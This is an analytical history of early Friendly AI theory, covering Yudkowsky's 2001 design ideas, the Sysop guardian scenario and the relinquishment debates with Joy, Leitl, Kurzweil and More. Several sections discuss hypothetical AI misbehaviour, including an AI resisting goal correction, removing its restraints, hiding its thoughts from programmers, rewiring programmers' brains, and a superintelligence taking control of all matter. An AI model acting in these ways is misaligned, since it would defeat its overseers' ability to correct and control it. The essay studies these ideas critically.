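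In March 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that with enough superintelligence he and another list member would arrive at the same truth "no matter what ideas we started out with", but he went on to allow that mature Powers might be sensitive to their initial conditions. At the time, he worried more that a newly enhanced human would run amok on the way to superintelligence. If initial conditions do matter, the goals that programmers give a seed AI could decide what happens to everyone. By December 2004, Yudkowsky was calling his earlier belief in the inevitable benevolence of superintelligences a mistake.

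## The case for Friendliness first and what the 2001 theory proposed

In September 2000, Yudkowsky set aside "Coding a Transhuman AI" to write what he expected to be a small addition about the goals an AI should have. The following April, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) offered the extropians a draft more than twice as long as the rest of "Coding a Transhuman AI". The Institute launched the finished version on 15 June.

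Yudkowsky had once expected a superintelligence to treat people well whatever its makers had done, but he had dropped that view by 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that before an AI can rewrite itself, its programmers must make it want to benefit people and want to correct its own idea of what benefits them.

He divided the work into content (getting a particular decision right), acquisition (learning how to make such decisions) and structure (wanting to learn). Anyone who builds an AI capable of harming people will already have made it good at learning facts, so he expected general AI researchers to do much of the work on content and acquisition. But an AI can be very good at learning and still not want to learn better goals. Programmers have to build in that desire, and they may not get another chance once the AI can defend the goals it has.

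Yudkowsky also wanted designers to plan for the worst case. Someone planning a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic when estimating revenue, but ten times as much as expected, mostly fifteen-ton trucks, when deciding how strong to make it. Similarly, he asked designers to assume that an AI would reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, that it would have its own nanotechnology, that it could hide its thoughts, and that its programmers would make basic philosophical mistakes. He thought this very fast takeoff was also the most likely kind. The stakes were another reason to plan for it. A traffic-control AI could endanger a few million people and a superintelligence billions, so a 0.1 per cent chance of a superintelligence deserves as much weight as the certainty of a traffic-control AI.

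*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the Institute's short introduction to the theory, applies this caution to dates. It says that cautious designers should be ready for AI in five years, even if a cautious forecast puts it thirty years away. The Institute compared the problem to the Y2K bug, which programmers could have avoided cheaply at the start but later had to fix at great cost. It knew of only one project advanced enough to begin the first steps towards Friendliness. It admitted that no project had yet achieved real AI, so the theory described a machine that nobody could build or test.

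### Selfishness and rebellion

Films had taught people to expect an AI to resent its makers. Yudkowsky thought this came from assuming that every mind works like a human one. In his example, a person punched in the nose feels an urge to punch back, while a young AI might only conclude that it had better not stand there next time. If it knew a little more about people, it might ask whether the punch was necessary and whether it should punch itself occasionally. To think of retaliating, it would have to work out that the attacker meant harm, that the target was the AI as a whole and not its memory or its work, and that hitting back can change how people behave later. People don't have to work this out because evolution gave them the instinct, and Yudkowsky argued that complicated instincts do not appear in a program by themselves.

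He often heard the objection that an AI would notice that retaliation is useful and that instinct is faster than reasoning, and would therefore give itself an instinct to retaliate. He answered that instincts help humans because neurons fire only about 200 times a second, which is too slow for reasoning during a fight. An AI on a processor running at two billion ticks a second would save perhaps a millisecond, and the instinct would sometimes make it retaliate when doing so worked against its goals. Judged by those goals, adding the instinct would be a mistake.

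Yudkowsky explained selfishness in the same way. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so it produced creatures whose goals centre on themselves. He argued that evolution added this trait to minds, and that an AI without it would not be suppressing anything. Evolution also made people biased in their own favour. He imagined four equally able candidates for chief of a tribe. The first admits to wanting the perks. The second wants to help the tribe but promises only to do as well as anyone else. The third also wants to help and promises to do far better than his rivals, which he sincerely but wrongly believes. The fourth makes the same promise as a lie, and people are good at spotting lies. The third candidate wins, so evolution favours people who sincerely overrate themselves. An AI that programmers had designed directly would not have this evolutionary history.

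This is a good argument against expecting resentment or vanity, but it doesn't rule out conflict. Yudkowsky's own example was a traffic controller that starts running over pedestrians to increase speeds because it has never considered that this is bad. An AI could also seek power or protect itself because that helps it achieve another goal. He accepted that any sufficiently intelligent mind, even one whose ultimate goal was to exterminate people, would find it useful to cooperate with them while they were its rough equals. But only an AI that programmers had made Friendly in advance would keep helping people after it no longer needed to.

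He therefore put little faith in containment, writing, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." A mind that understands its own code can remove restraints it doesn't want, and a superintelligence could find gaps in any others. The claim is weaker for a young AI. The Institute concedes in its introduction that an "infantlike" AI that tried to stop its programmers from changing it would probably fail. Containment might therefore work for a while, and programmers would have to get the goals right in that time.

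Yudkowsky wanted safeguards, but only ones the AI would agree with. An AI that wants to help people should also want protection against radiation flipping a bit in its goals. His test for any feature was whether the AI would put it back if someone deleted it.

### Supergoals and subgoals

*What is Friendly AI?* illustrates the theory with an AI that paints cars green in a factory. The AI values a *supergoal* for its own sake, and a *subgoal* only because it expects the subgoal to lead to a supergoal. In a Friendly AI, painting cars green is a subgoal of producing cars, which is a subgoal of giving people the cars they want. Giving people those cars is in turn a subgoal of Friendliness, the only supergoal.

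The value of each subgoal depends on the AI's prediction of whether it will achieve the larger goal. Suppose satisfying a buyer is worth 100 to the AI, and it thinks a green car has an 80 per cent chance of doing so and a red car a 50 per cent chance. Green is then worth 80 and red 50. If the AI learns that buyers now prefer red and raises red's chance to 90 per cent, it switches to red without anyone having to overrule an attachment to green.

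Yudkowsky called a system that works this way throughout "cleanly causal". He warned programmers never to turn one of their own subgoals into a supergoal for the AI. For example, programmers who want the AI to spend most of its time improving itself might be tempted to make self-improvement a supergoal. He said they should instead explain that they want this because a more capable Friendly AI could help people more. The AI would then have no reason to improve itself in a way that hurt people.

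This structure doesn't define Friendliness. Yudkowsky's working definition was "volition-based Friendliness", under which the AI should not cause pain, death or alteration that people have not consented to, should try to do something about these when they happen, and should try to fulfil people's requests. He didn't claim that this definition was final, so the AI would need a way to revise it.

### Treating instructions as evidence

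Now suppose that someone has made green paint the AI's supergoal, and the factory decides to switch to red. If the AI lets the programmers change its goal, it will paint fewer cars green. That is a worse result by its present goal, so it resists, even though it has no selfish motive. It would also resist any attempt to make it more open to correction, for the same reason.

Yudkowsky's solution was *external reference semantics*. The AI treats its description of the goal as a hypothesis about something outside itself, as it would treat a belief about the colour of the sky. It tries to give cars the colour they should have, which is probably green, rather than simply to make them green. When a programmer types "red", the AI treats that as evidence about the right colour.

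Yudkowsky worked through such a case with made-up numbers for an action that is either Friendly or unFriendly. With his numbers applied to the painter example, the AI imagines 100,000 possible worlds and starts out 90 per cent sure that green is right.

| | Programmer approves of green | Programmer objects | Programmer does not comment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green is right | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
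| Green is wrong | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

If the programmer objects, the AI must be in one of the 9,009 worlds where that happens. Green is wrong in 9,000 of them, so the chance that it is wrong rises from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent. A single objection has this much effect because the AI thinks programmers would almost never object to green if it were right. If the programmer says nothing, the AI's confidence in green rises slightly, to about 95 per cent, because programmers comment more often when something is wrong.

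The uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the AI's current description of the goal, and that description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of achieving the real goal. The AI can raise that chance by learning what is wrong with the description, so it should avoid anything that would cut it off from its programmers.

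The simpler goal of satisfying the programmers would let the AI succeed by rewiring their brains so that any colour pleased them. If its goal were instead to achieve whatever its goal file contains, it could replace the contents with something easier. Neither trick works with external reference semantics, because changing a programmer's brain or a file does not change which colour was right.

This fills a gap in Yudkowsky's earlier design, in which the AI assumed that one option was "most correct" but might have had no way to find out which. The AI can now ask its programmers, but it believes they are reliable mainly because they told it so. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular and said the AI could check their record. If they call statements 99 per cent certain and one in five turns out to be wrong, it will learn to read "99" as "80". He therefore told programmers never to exaggerate,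 even to prevent a disaster.

He also warned that uncertainty is not enough. If an AI calls its goals probable but changes them only when a programmer presses a certain key, its real goal may be whatever the key controls. Even with a better design, the AI stays open to correction only while it has doubts. If it becomes certain of a wrong answer, it will defend that answer as firmly as the first painter defended green. According to the summary of the document on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the AI needs this feature, called external reference semantics, by the time it can resist changes to its goals.

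### Tracing moral beliefs to their sources

The AI will eventually ask how the programmers know what is right. Suppose they have approved the colours of 4,000 cars one at a time. They probably followed a general rule, such as giving buyers the colour they ask for. An AI that works out the rule can make a good guess about the next car without asking. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to consider the reasons people have for such a rule.

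He called these sources *shapers*. One is the belief that all people count equally, which rests on what he called moral symmetry, the feeling that someone who wants to treat one person differently must point to a relevant difference. He illustrated this with a proposal to give less weight to the requests of people whose surnames begin with P, because they are supposedly responsible for 90 per cent of all mime performances. If a programmer gave the painter this reason for putting such buyers at the back of the queue, the painter could check the figure and find it false. It would also notice that she had felt a need to justify treating them differently. It could therefore keep her principle, drop the false claim, and conclude that these buyers should wait no longer than anyone else.

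*Anchors* deal with judgements that people can't fully explain. Suppose the programmer objects to a new paint and gives a bad reason. The AI can refute her reason without concluding that the paint is fine. With an anchor, the AI assumes that something in her thinking led to the objection, and it looks for a better reason before using the paint.

Yudkowsky hoped this would make the result independent of who did the programming. People defending their morals usually appeal to something their listeners also accept. He expected two AIs that learned from two different people's justifications to differ less than the people did, and perhaps to be identical if both people wanted that. He knew many justifications are excuses for what people already wanted, but he thought an AI that began with a belief in altruism and a distrust of excuses could tell the excuses from the real reasons.

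This might work if people's reasons do lead back to the same few sources. If they don't, the AI has to choose between them, and its choice depends on the standard its programmers gave it at the start. Yudkowsky supported the idea with an account of evolved human psychology, but he had no AI to test it on. He also expected a young AI to be bad at this kind of reasoning, so shapers could do little to protect people from its early mistakes.

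### Asking whether the makers were mistaken

*Causal validity semantics*, which Yudkowsky had called "causal rewrite semantics" in the April draft, deals with mistakes in how the AI came to be what it is. Suppose the painter believes in green only because a programmer typed the word, and the next day the programmer says she misread the order. The AI should see that its belief came from a mistake and drop it. If a bug in its code gives green extra weight, it should treat that weight as a mistake too.

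According to the Alignment Forum, this feature includes external reference semantics as well as shapers and anchors, and is meant to let the AI recover even from mistakes in those ideas. Programmers could start teaching it with spelling errors and move on to errors of thought. Yudkowsky also proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI would imagine having an older, worse design and work out whether it could have overcome that design's faults.

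He was preparing for what he called a philosophical crisis, in which an AI finds a mistake so basic that it can no longer trust most of what it has learned. An honest mistake would rarely cause such a crisis, because the AI could still use the methods its programmers had taught it to check everything else. A deliberate lie might cause one, because programmers who lied about the AI's goals could also have lied about those methods.

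It is hard to decide which causes count as mistakes. Misreading an order clearly counts. But suppose the programmer serves the highest bidder first because she grew up in a society that did so. The AI has to decide whether this is an accident of her upbringing or part of what she meant to teach. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to follow an idealised version of its makers, but it can only work out what that version would be like by using the same judgement that may be at fault.

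### Injunctions and controlled ascent

An AI that accepts correction can still do terrible damage before anyone corrects it. Yudkowsky illustrated this with comic dialogues in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of him. In a version with causal validity semantics, the AI readily agrees to revise its goal, but it has already transformed the American Midwest. In the last version, the AI asks before acting, because a ten-second delay would do little harm if it is right, while obliterating the Midwest would do a great deal if it is wrong.

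*Injunctions* are rules that the AI follows even when they seem unnecessary in a particular case, just as a careful traveller always leaves for the airport half an hour early. The car painter might have a rule to ask before repainting everything in stock. An *ethical injunction* has no exceptions, because the AI is more likely to break it by mistake than for a good reason. Yudkowsky's example was that an AI should never hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. This holds even if a young AI expects them to panic and rewrite it when they find out what it is thinking, because they would probably be right to do so.

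He could imagine a superintelligence having good reasons to keep something from him, so the rule would have to end eventually. But a young AI that decides it is wise enough to ignore the rule has probably gone wrong. He tentatively proposed letting the AI set the rule aside once it was well above human intelligence. He thought this was probably safe because an AI, unlike a person, would not be tempted to overrate itself when a rule became inconvenient, though it could still measure its intelligence wrongly. He also accepted that an AI that had stopped being Friendly probably wouldn't care about injunctions at all.

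In a *controlled ascent*, programmers ask an AI on the verge of a hard takeoff to wait while they catch up on its Friendliness. The AI has a reason to agree as long as it thinks they may know something about its goal that it doesn't. But this works only if the programmers notice in time that a takeoff is possible and the AI is already Friendly enough to wait.

### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

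Yudkowsky intended this machinery for a *Transition Guide*, a superintelligence that would safely develop nanotechnology and later technologies and guide humanity through the Singularity. It would thus be the protector in his plan to prevent nanowar. He expected the first self-improving AI to gain nearly absolute physical power whatever anyone intended, so he thought the important question was how it would use that power.

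In the *Sysop Scenario*, named after the system operator of a computer network, the Guide would create or become an operating system for all the matter in human space. Just as ordinary computers stop one program from writing in another's memory, the Sysop would make it impossible to kill, injure or alter people without their permission, and would otherwise leave them free. Some people objected that no Friendly AI would take so much power. Yudkowsky answered that they were confusing power over matter with the way human dictators treat people.

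Yudkowsky knew that a rule of consent leaves hard cases. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, a citizen who goes mad may suffer for thousands of years because nobody can help without consent, which the citizen is too damaged to give. Yudkowsky copied the passage into his document and added questions, including why the citizen had not authorised help in advance.

The case for such a guardian started from the old choice between Singularity and extinction, which Yudkowsky put to the extropians again in June 2002. The reasoning was that even a small risk of extinction adds up if it recurs every year. At 1 per cent a year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five. On this view, humanity can survive indefinitely only if something ends the recurring risk, such as a Friendly superintelligence.

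This is convincing only if the risk stays high. If it starts at 10 per cent a century and halves every century, humanity has about an 81 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely without a guardian. Building the guardian could also be fatal. Still, anyone who expects more and more people to gain access to increasingly powerful weapons has little reason to think the risk will fall by itself.

Eugen Leitl objected on moral grounds, telling Yudkowsky that absolute control and absolute enforcement were "intrinsically evil", whoever was in charge. He did not trust any human being to build such an AI, and he expected permanent enforcement of one set of rules to lead to stagnation. Michael M. Butler, whom Yudkowsky quotes in *Creating Friendly AI*, had a related worry. He thought the question of whom to trust matters more as power becomes concentrated, because cooperation depends on the parties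 being roughly equal.

Yudkowsky asked Leitl whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil. He saw no moral difference between physically preventing someone from firing a gun at another person and threatening the shooter with life in prison, except that prevention works better and causes less fear and pain. He asked why it would be evil to make slavery impossible when societies already outlaw it. He agreed that adjusting people's minds so that they never planned a crime would be entirely evil. He also argued that people might have fewer choices without a Sysop, because if several parties had complete control over matter, a society might need very harsh rules to protect its members from one another.

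The argument about slavery is good when people are sure that an act is wrong. It is weaker when they may be mistaken, because imperfect enforcement lets some people break a bad law and show others that it is bad. Nobody could do that under a Sysop with a mistaken rule. Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI could recognise good arguments against its rules, including Leitl's. That helps only if the AI is Friendly, and Leitl did not believe that anyone could be trusted to make it so.

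Yudkowsky insisted that the Sysop was logically separate from Friendly AI, and that a Friendly AI might turn out to be one mind among equals. He said he had stopped talking about the Sysop scenario and wished he had never raised it, because it kept people from understanding the rest of the theory.

### Hibbard's criticisms

The Institute condensed its design advice into a short set of guidelines. Hibbard criticized them in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), which he posted to SL4 and another AI list that May. His political objection was that they left too little room for government regulation, and he also raised several technical objections.

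He complained that the guidelines depend on terms that lack rigorous definitions, including "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions". A company could call its AI Friendly while deciding for itself what counted as a mistake, and the painter might then learn that "good" means whatever sells the most cars.

Hibbard also criticized the definition of Friendliness itself. To apply it, an AI would have to know most people well enough to separate what all humans share from what varies between them, and then work out what kind of altruism the shared and commonly varying parts support. Hibbard argued that only a superintelligence could do this, which left programmers free to choose the values that guide the AI until then. Yudkowsky had provided volition-based Friendliness as a starting point for that period, but it is only a few phrases in English, and programmers would still have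 to decide what they mean when, for example, two people make conflicting requests.

Hibbard also thought that the theory relied too much on Bayesian reasoning, the kind of calculation in the table above, and too little on learning from experience. He argued that intelligence depends on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat what works. To do this well, the system needs a model of the world so that it can work out which of its earlier actions led to a later success. Yudkowsky did discuss reinforcement, and argued that much of it would follow from Bayesian reasoning about causes. But he left the general problem of learning to whoever built the AI. The painter, for example, has to understand cars, colours and people before it can treat "red" as evidence. Yudkowsky admitted that the general problem was probably harder than making an AI want to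 learn Friendliness.

The Institute replied, and a long discussion followed on SL4. One defence, as Hibbard summarised it, was that the guidelines were about minds that derive their own values. He answered that values can only come from other values. *Creating Friendly AI* supports his answer, since Yudkowsky expected an AI to overcome people's excuses only if it started with a belief in altruism. Ben Goertzel suggested that much of the disagreement came from differences in how quickly each side expected the Singularity to develop.

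MIRI republished *Creating Friendly AI* after taking its present name, without a warning on the title page or in the preface that the theory is out of date. Yudkowsky replaced the theory with another in 2004, and he now disowns the paper along with other writings from 2001 and earlier.

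## The case for holding back

Yudkowsky assumed, in both his plan for a race and his first theory of Friendly AI, that someone should build a superintelligence soon. Others thought it would be safer to wait, or never to build one. Bill Joy asked scientists to give up the most dangerous technologies. Eugene Leitl wanted AI researchers to hold off until humanity was less vulnerable, and some extropians wanted to improve human minds before anyone built an artificial one. Bill Hibbard expected companies and governments to build powerful AIs, and wanted voters to make them do it in everyone's interest.

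### Joy's case for relinquishment

In the autumn of 1998, Joy got talking in a hotel bar with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind. Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil and took the claim seriously. Joy had developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and co-designed three microprocessors. He now wondered whether his work would help others build a replacement for the human species.

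Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics share a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because their products can copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that programs could copy themselves out of control, but at worst they took down a network. A replicator loose in the physical world could do far more damage.

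These technologies would also be easier to obtain. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons usually required large-scale work. Joy thought that knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies, so small groups and even individuals could use them to cause what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Knowledge is harder to contain than uranium because people can copy it freely. Companies were doing most of the research, and competition and the prospect of huge profits would give them reason to continue.

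Joy expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030. He thought it would then be a small step to robots that made improved copies of themselves. His long struggle to make software reliable had taught him that people overestimate how well they can design things, so he did not expect such robots to turn out as their designers hoped.

Joy considered whether people might escape into space, but he asked who would take responsibility for those left behind, and whether the same problems would follow those who left. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that the shield might attack the biosphere itself, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice. By this he meant a decision not to develop the technologies that are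 too dangerous, even if that meant not pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

Joy's main example was biological weapons. The United States stopped developing them without asking any other country to do the same, and treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy explained that biological weapons would take an enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily, so the United States would have been arming its enemies by inventing them.

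This reasoning doesn't require everyone to cooperate. If rivals can get a weapon only by copying the leader, the leader protects itself by not inventing it. But the argument fails when rivals can develop the weapon themselves. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty, which provided for no inspectors, and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme.

Joy knew that checking compliance would be difficult. Atomic tests give off radioactivity that other countries can measure, and in 1945 it was reasonably easy to separate military from commercial nuclear work, but the new technologies have no such dividing line. He therefore wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories, with new legal protection for the trade secrets that inspectors would see. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report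 violations even at great personal sacrifice. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

### The replies of Kurzweil and More

Kurzweil agreed with much of this, and in public discussions he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected to how much Joy wanted to give up. He argued that no government could shut down nanotechnology as if it were one project, because it was the result of a trend towards smaller parts in every branch of technology. He thought a country that gave up such broad fields would ruin its economy and deny treatments to millions of sick people. He also argued that the work would continue underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it.

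Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, which rules out particular designs and leaves the rest of the field alone. One example was the Foresight Institute's proposed guideline against machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a replicator has to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance.

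Kurzweil offered computer viruses as a test case. When they first appeared, people feared they would destroy computer networks, but defences developed alongside them. He put the damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people got from computers and networks, and he expected a much stronger response to a replicator that could kill. But programmers learned to stop viruses by letting some through and repairing the damage, and nobody could learn that way from a replicator that destroyed the biosphere within days.

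Joy and Kurzweil continued to debate whether people should embrace such a future or try to stop it, including in the Hoover Institution programme *FUTURE SHOCK*, which they recorded in December 2001.

Max More was much harsher in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He complained that Joy had read almost nothing by the people who had been thinking about these dangers for twelve years, and he called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He argued that six billion people would not all give up technologies that offered them wealth, health and military power, and that the world had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. More accepted narrow, voluntary limits of Kurzweil's kind, but he expected less cautious developers to ignore them. If only responsible people held back, they would be disarming themselves. He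 therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and put more thought into defences, including ways to limit a runaway superintelligent AI.

More's ethical objection was that delay also kills people. He described ageing and death as the extinction of humanity one person at a time, and he thought the technologies Joy feared could prevent it. Roughly one person in a hundred dies each year. If the new technologies could prevent nearly all of these deaths, a ten-year delay would kill about 10 per cent of the people now alive. Judged only by its effect on people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than ten percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations should accept it for a much smaller reduction.

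More did not think such a calculation could settle the matter. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might still be wrong, because he valued knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits above mere survival. People who don't share those values have no reason to accept a higher risk of death for the sake of them.

### The missing "we"

Joy kept writing that "we" must relinquish these technologies. Yudkowsky thought this proposal failed because humanity isn't united enough to carry it out. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, he replied that if humanity had that kind of unity, it could end world hunger much more easily. He suggested that before anyone claimed to be able to turn the whole planet away from computing, they should do a trial run by getting every country to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

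The most he could imagine was an official ban in the United States and most other countries. As computers improved, AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then smaller groups, then a lone hacker. Eventually someone might create it by accident. A ban would delay AI by a few years and ensure that someone who defied the ban built it first.

Yudkowsky did not think this was true of every technology. Public hostility might keep human cloning rare, expensive and secret, and its opponents would count that as a success. But if a single superintelligence can transform the world, keeping superintelligences rare achieves nothing. Relinquishment has to prevent the first one, and Yudkowsky could see no way to do that, though he later called for a halt to AI development.

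Yudkowsky thought that even an unsuccessful campaign for a ban would do harm. It would spread the idea that AI is evil, making it harder to persuade AI researchers to take Friendliness seriously. If the campaign succeeded, AI projects would go into hiding and the theory would stop spreading through universities. He recommended choosing the technology one wants first and speeding it up, which he called selective support. A ban does nothing until its supporters have enough political power to impose it, while even the first person to help a favoured project makes some difference.

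Everything after the official ban in this story depends on cheap hardware, because a lone hacker can build an AI only if they can afford the computer. If the first dangerous AI needs a machine that only a few organisations can afford, the "we" who must hold back includes only those organisations and the governments with power over them. Joy's example of biological weapons also involved far fewer than six billion decisions.

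### Leitl's fear of fast-growing minds

Leitl cared more about preventing a catastrophe than about winning agreement. In September 2000 he told the extropians that if a facility posed a convincing "Armageddon class" threat, he would destroy it with a nuclear weapon, and that this should be standard procedure. He compared himself to the Peacers, characters in a Vinge novel who suppress dangerous technology by force. In *Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked whether Leitl was so sure that he knew better than the people inside. He also asked whether Leitl would really bomb them if they were clever enough to have built an AI, had worked hard on Friendliness, and told him that the chances were as good as they would ever be.

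Two days later, Yudkowsky warned that a mistake would let grey goo kill a planet full of people. Leitl answered that anyone who could credibly build grey goo would also be a target for a warhead. He added that both technologies were probably still several decades away, and he wanted to use that time to look for solutions.

Leitl was most afraid of AIs produced by an evolutionary process, in which programmers let programs vary and keep the ones that do best. Evolution favours whatever survives and multiplies, and a programmer may not notice what other traits it has favoured. Leitl later told Yudkowsky that he did not care what such AIs wanted. He thought that if they were big, fast, powerful and growing exponentially, and had plans of their own, they would be dangerous to anything in their way.

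In an October 2000 post that Hanson quoted, Leitl argued that the danger from AIs depended on how fast they grew. Slow-growing AIs would have a reason to return human kindness, while to fast-growing ones people would be "just reabsorbable scaffold". Since nobody knew which kind would come first, he recommended caution. Hanson answered that it was hard to argue against caution, but that if one thing must die for another to be born, it isn't obvious which to prefer. Leitl thought it was obvious, because he counted anything that ended an enjoyable existence as evil.

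Hal Finney, another regular on the list, broke the feared catastrophe into four steps. The evolutionary method would have to produce an AI, and that AI would have to improve itself without hitting a bottleneck, want to wipe out humans, and succeed. If each step has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 6 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 66 per cent. Listing the steps makes the catastrophe look less certain, but Leitl had never claimed that it was certain. He thought any more than negligible risk of human extinction was unacceptable, and 6 per cent is far more than negligible.

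Brian Atkins, by then director of the Singularity Institute, told Leitl that the Institute had no plans at that point to use evolutionary programming. He added that Leitl's own field might do more to open Pandora's box. Leitl was interested in building circuits out of molecules, and the researcher Hugo de Garis was just waiting for faster processors.

Atkins also forwarded a message in which Goertzel said he had no big concerns about AIs turning evil by themselves, because they would grow up serving people and not in a world of predators and prey. The message included an extract from Goertzel's forthcoming book that gives Leitl some support. In it, Goertzel imagined a selfish AI joining a community of compassionate AIs. The selfish AI has an advantage, so other people introduce their own selfish AIs, and the compassionate society breaks down. The only workable defence he could think of was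 for the compassionate AIs to refuse to deal with the selfish ones, but he admitted that they would find it hard to tell which were which.

Atkins thought the debate was a waste of time, since there were no "Turing Police" to stop anyone and he saw none developing. Leitl replied, "Perhaps there should be one." He said he would once never have dreamed of holding this position. But he didn't intend to campaign for it, because he was no good at politics and did not expect the threat to matter for two or three decades. Samantha Atkins, another list member, told him that his attitude was based on fear and that he should be looking for ways to guide what was going to develop anyway.

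### The arithmetic of intolerable risk

The argument resumed in the spring of 2001. Leitl wrote that Joy was "right on the money", but he dismissed the word "relinquishment" and wanted to know whether it was too much to ask people to "just hold the horses until we're ready".

Yudkowsky answered that it was. Nobody can eliminate every existential risk, he argued, so the aim should be to make the total as small as possible, for example by developing Friendly AI before nanotechnology. He thought that people who find any such risk intolerable end up taking a larger one. They would prefer a 1 per cent chance of no risk, combined with a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk, to a certain 20 per cent risk. The total risk of the first option is

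0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 60 per cent = 59.4 per cent,

which is almost three times as high as 20 per cent. In his example, the 60 per cent risk comes from rogue groups that develop AI or nanotechnology in secret because everyone else has stopped. In *Creating Friendly AI* he used even more lopsided numbers, a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk and a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk. That comes to 85.5 per cent, again against 20.

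Yudkowsky's arithmetic is correct, but he made up the inputs. He assumed that holding back almost never works, that a failed attempt triples the danger, and that going ahead carries only a 20 per cent risk. The first row below gives his example, and each of the other rows changes one or more of these assumptions.

| Chance that holding back works | Risk if it works | Risk if it fails | Total risk of holding back | Risk of going ahead | Safer choice |
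|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 60% | 59.4% | 20% | Go ahead |
| 70% | 0% | 60% | 18% | 20% | Hold back |
| 1% | 0% | 60% | 59.4% | 70% | Hold back |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 17% | 20% | Hold back |

With his other numbers unchanged, holding back is safer if it works more than two-thirds of the time. In the third row, holding back hardly ever works, as he believed, but AI itself is more dangerous. In the last row, holding back usually fails and only halves the risk when it works, but a failed attempt does no harm.

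Leitl thought building an AI was much more dangerous than Yudkowsky did. He asked for a delay, which may be easier to get than a permanent ban. He also expected the danger to be decades away, and if he was right, a delay of a few years from 2001 was unlikely to let a rogue group take the lead.

Joy doesn't fit Yudkowsky's description of him either. Yudkowsky wrote that Joy would take even a 1 per cent chance of avoiding all existential risk, whatever happened in the other 99 per cent of cases. Yet Joy had compared risks when he rejected Drexler's shield as at least as dangerous as the things it was meant to stop. He supported relinquishment because he thought it had worked before. He may have been too hopeful, but that would be a mistake about history and politics.

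Yudkowsky said he would reconsider if Leitl explained why slowing down reduces risk in as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it increases risk. The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick also pressed Leitl, asking how anyone would know when humanity was ready. Leitl replied that he meant making humanity less vulnerable. He thought AI was probably easier than uploading and might arrive explosively, because computers were improving much faster than people's ability to write software for them. The more computing power went unused, the further an AI could leap once somebody found the right program.

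Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist in Stockholm, objected that Leitl was assuming a sudden jump in software instead of gradual improvement. Leitl admitted the assumption and said posts that spelled out every assumption would take a day to write.

Yudkowsky also believed that hardware was running ahead, and drew the opposite conclusion. He thought faster computers make it easier to build an AI, but not a Friendly one. Each year of delay therefore lets less capable people build an AI and gives that AI more computing power to use as it grows. He wanted a Friendly AI built as soon as possible after computers became fast enough for any AI.

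If researchers stop working on AI while computers keep improving, the eventual leap gets bigger, which is a real difficulty for Leitl. A pause reduces that danger only if it also covers hardware, or if people use the time to find defences that improve faster than the threat. Leitl named no such defence in these exchanges, and he wanted to keep working on molecular circuits.

### Improving people first

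People could use the time to make themselves more intelligent. Leitl said he was only interested in "incremental patches to the human condition", and left the creation of new minds to Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Goertzel. Den Otter, who was determined to become superintelligent himself, had argued in August 1999 for putting intelligence enhancement or uploading before AI.

Den Otter thought an artificial superintelligence was a far worse weapon than nanotechnology. People might protect a base from grey goo by surrounding it with molten rock, or with inactive machines that the goo would identify as its own kind. A superintelligence would keep inventing new ways to get past each defence. He argued that a nanowar would kill many people but a hostile AI would kill everyone. The AI might even do so because of a reasoning error that it discovered five minutes later.

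Yudkowsky answered that the two were equally destructive but that an AI could have a conscience. He also thought an AI would be cheaper and more reliable than a modified human mind. He was not worried that enhancement would produce opponents of his project, because he expected more people to agree with him as they became more intelligent. Den Otter conceded that this might be true of people born with exceptional minds, who seemed to have a lot in common, but doubted that raising an ordinary person's intelligence would have the same effect.

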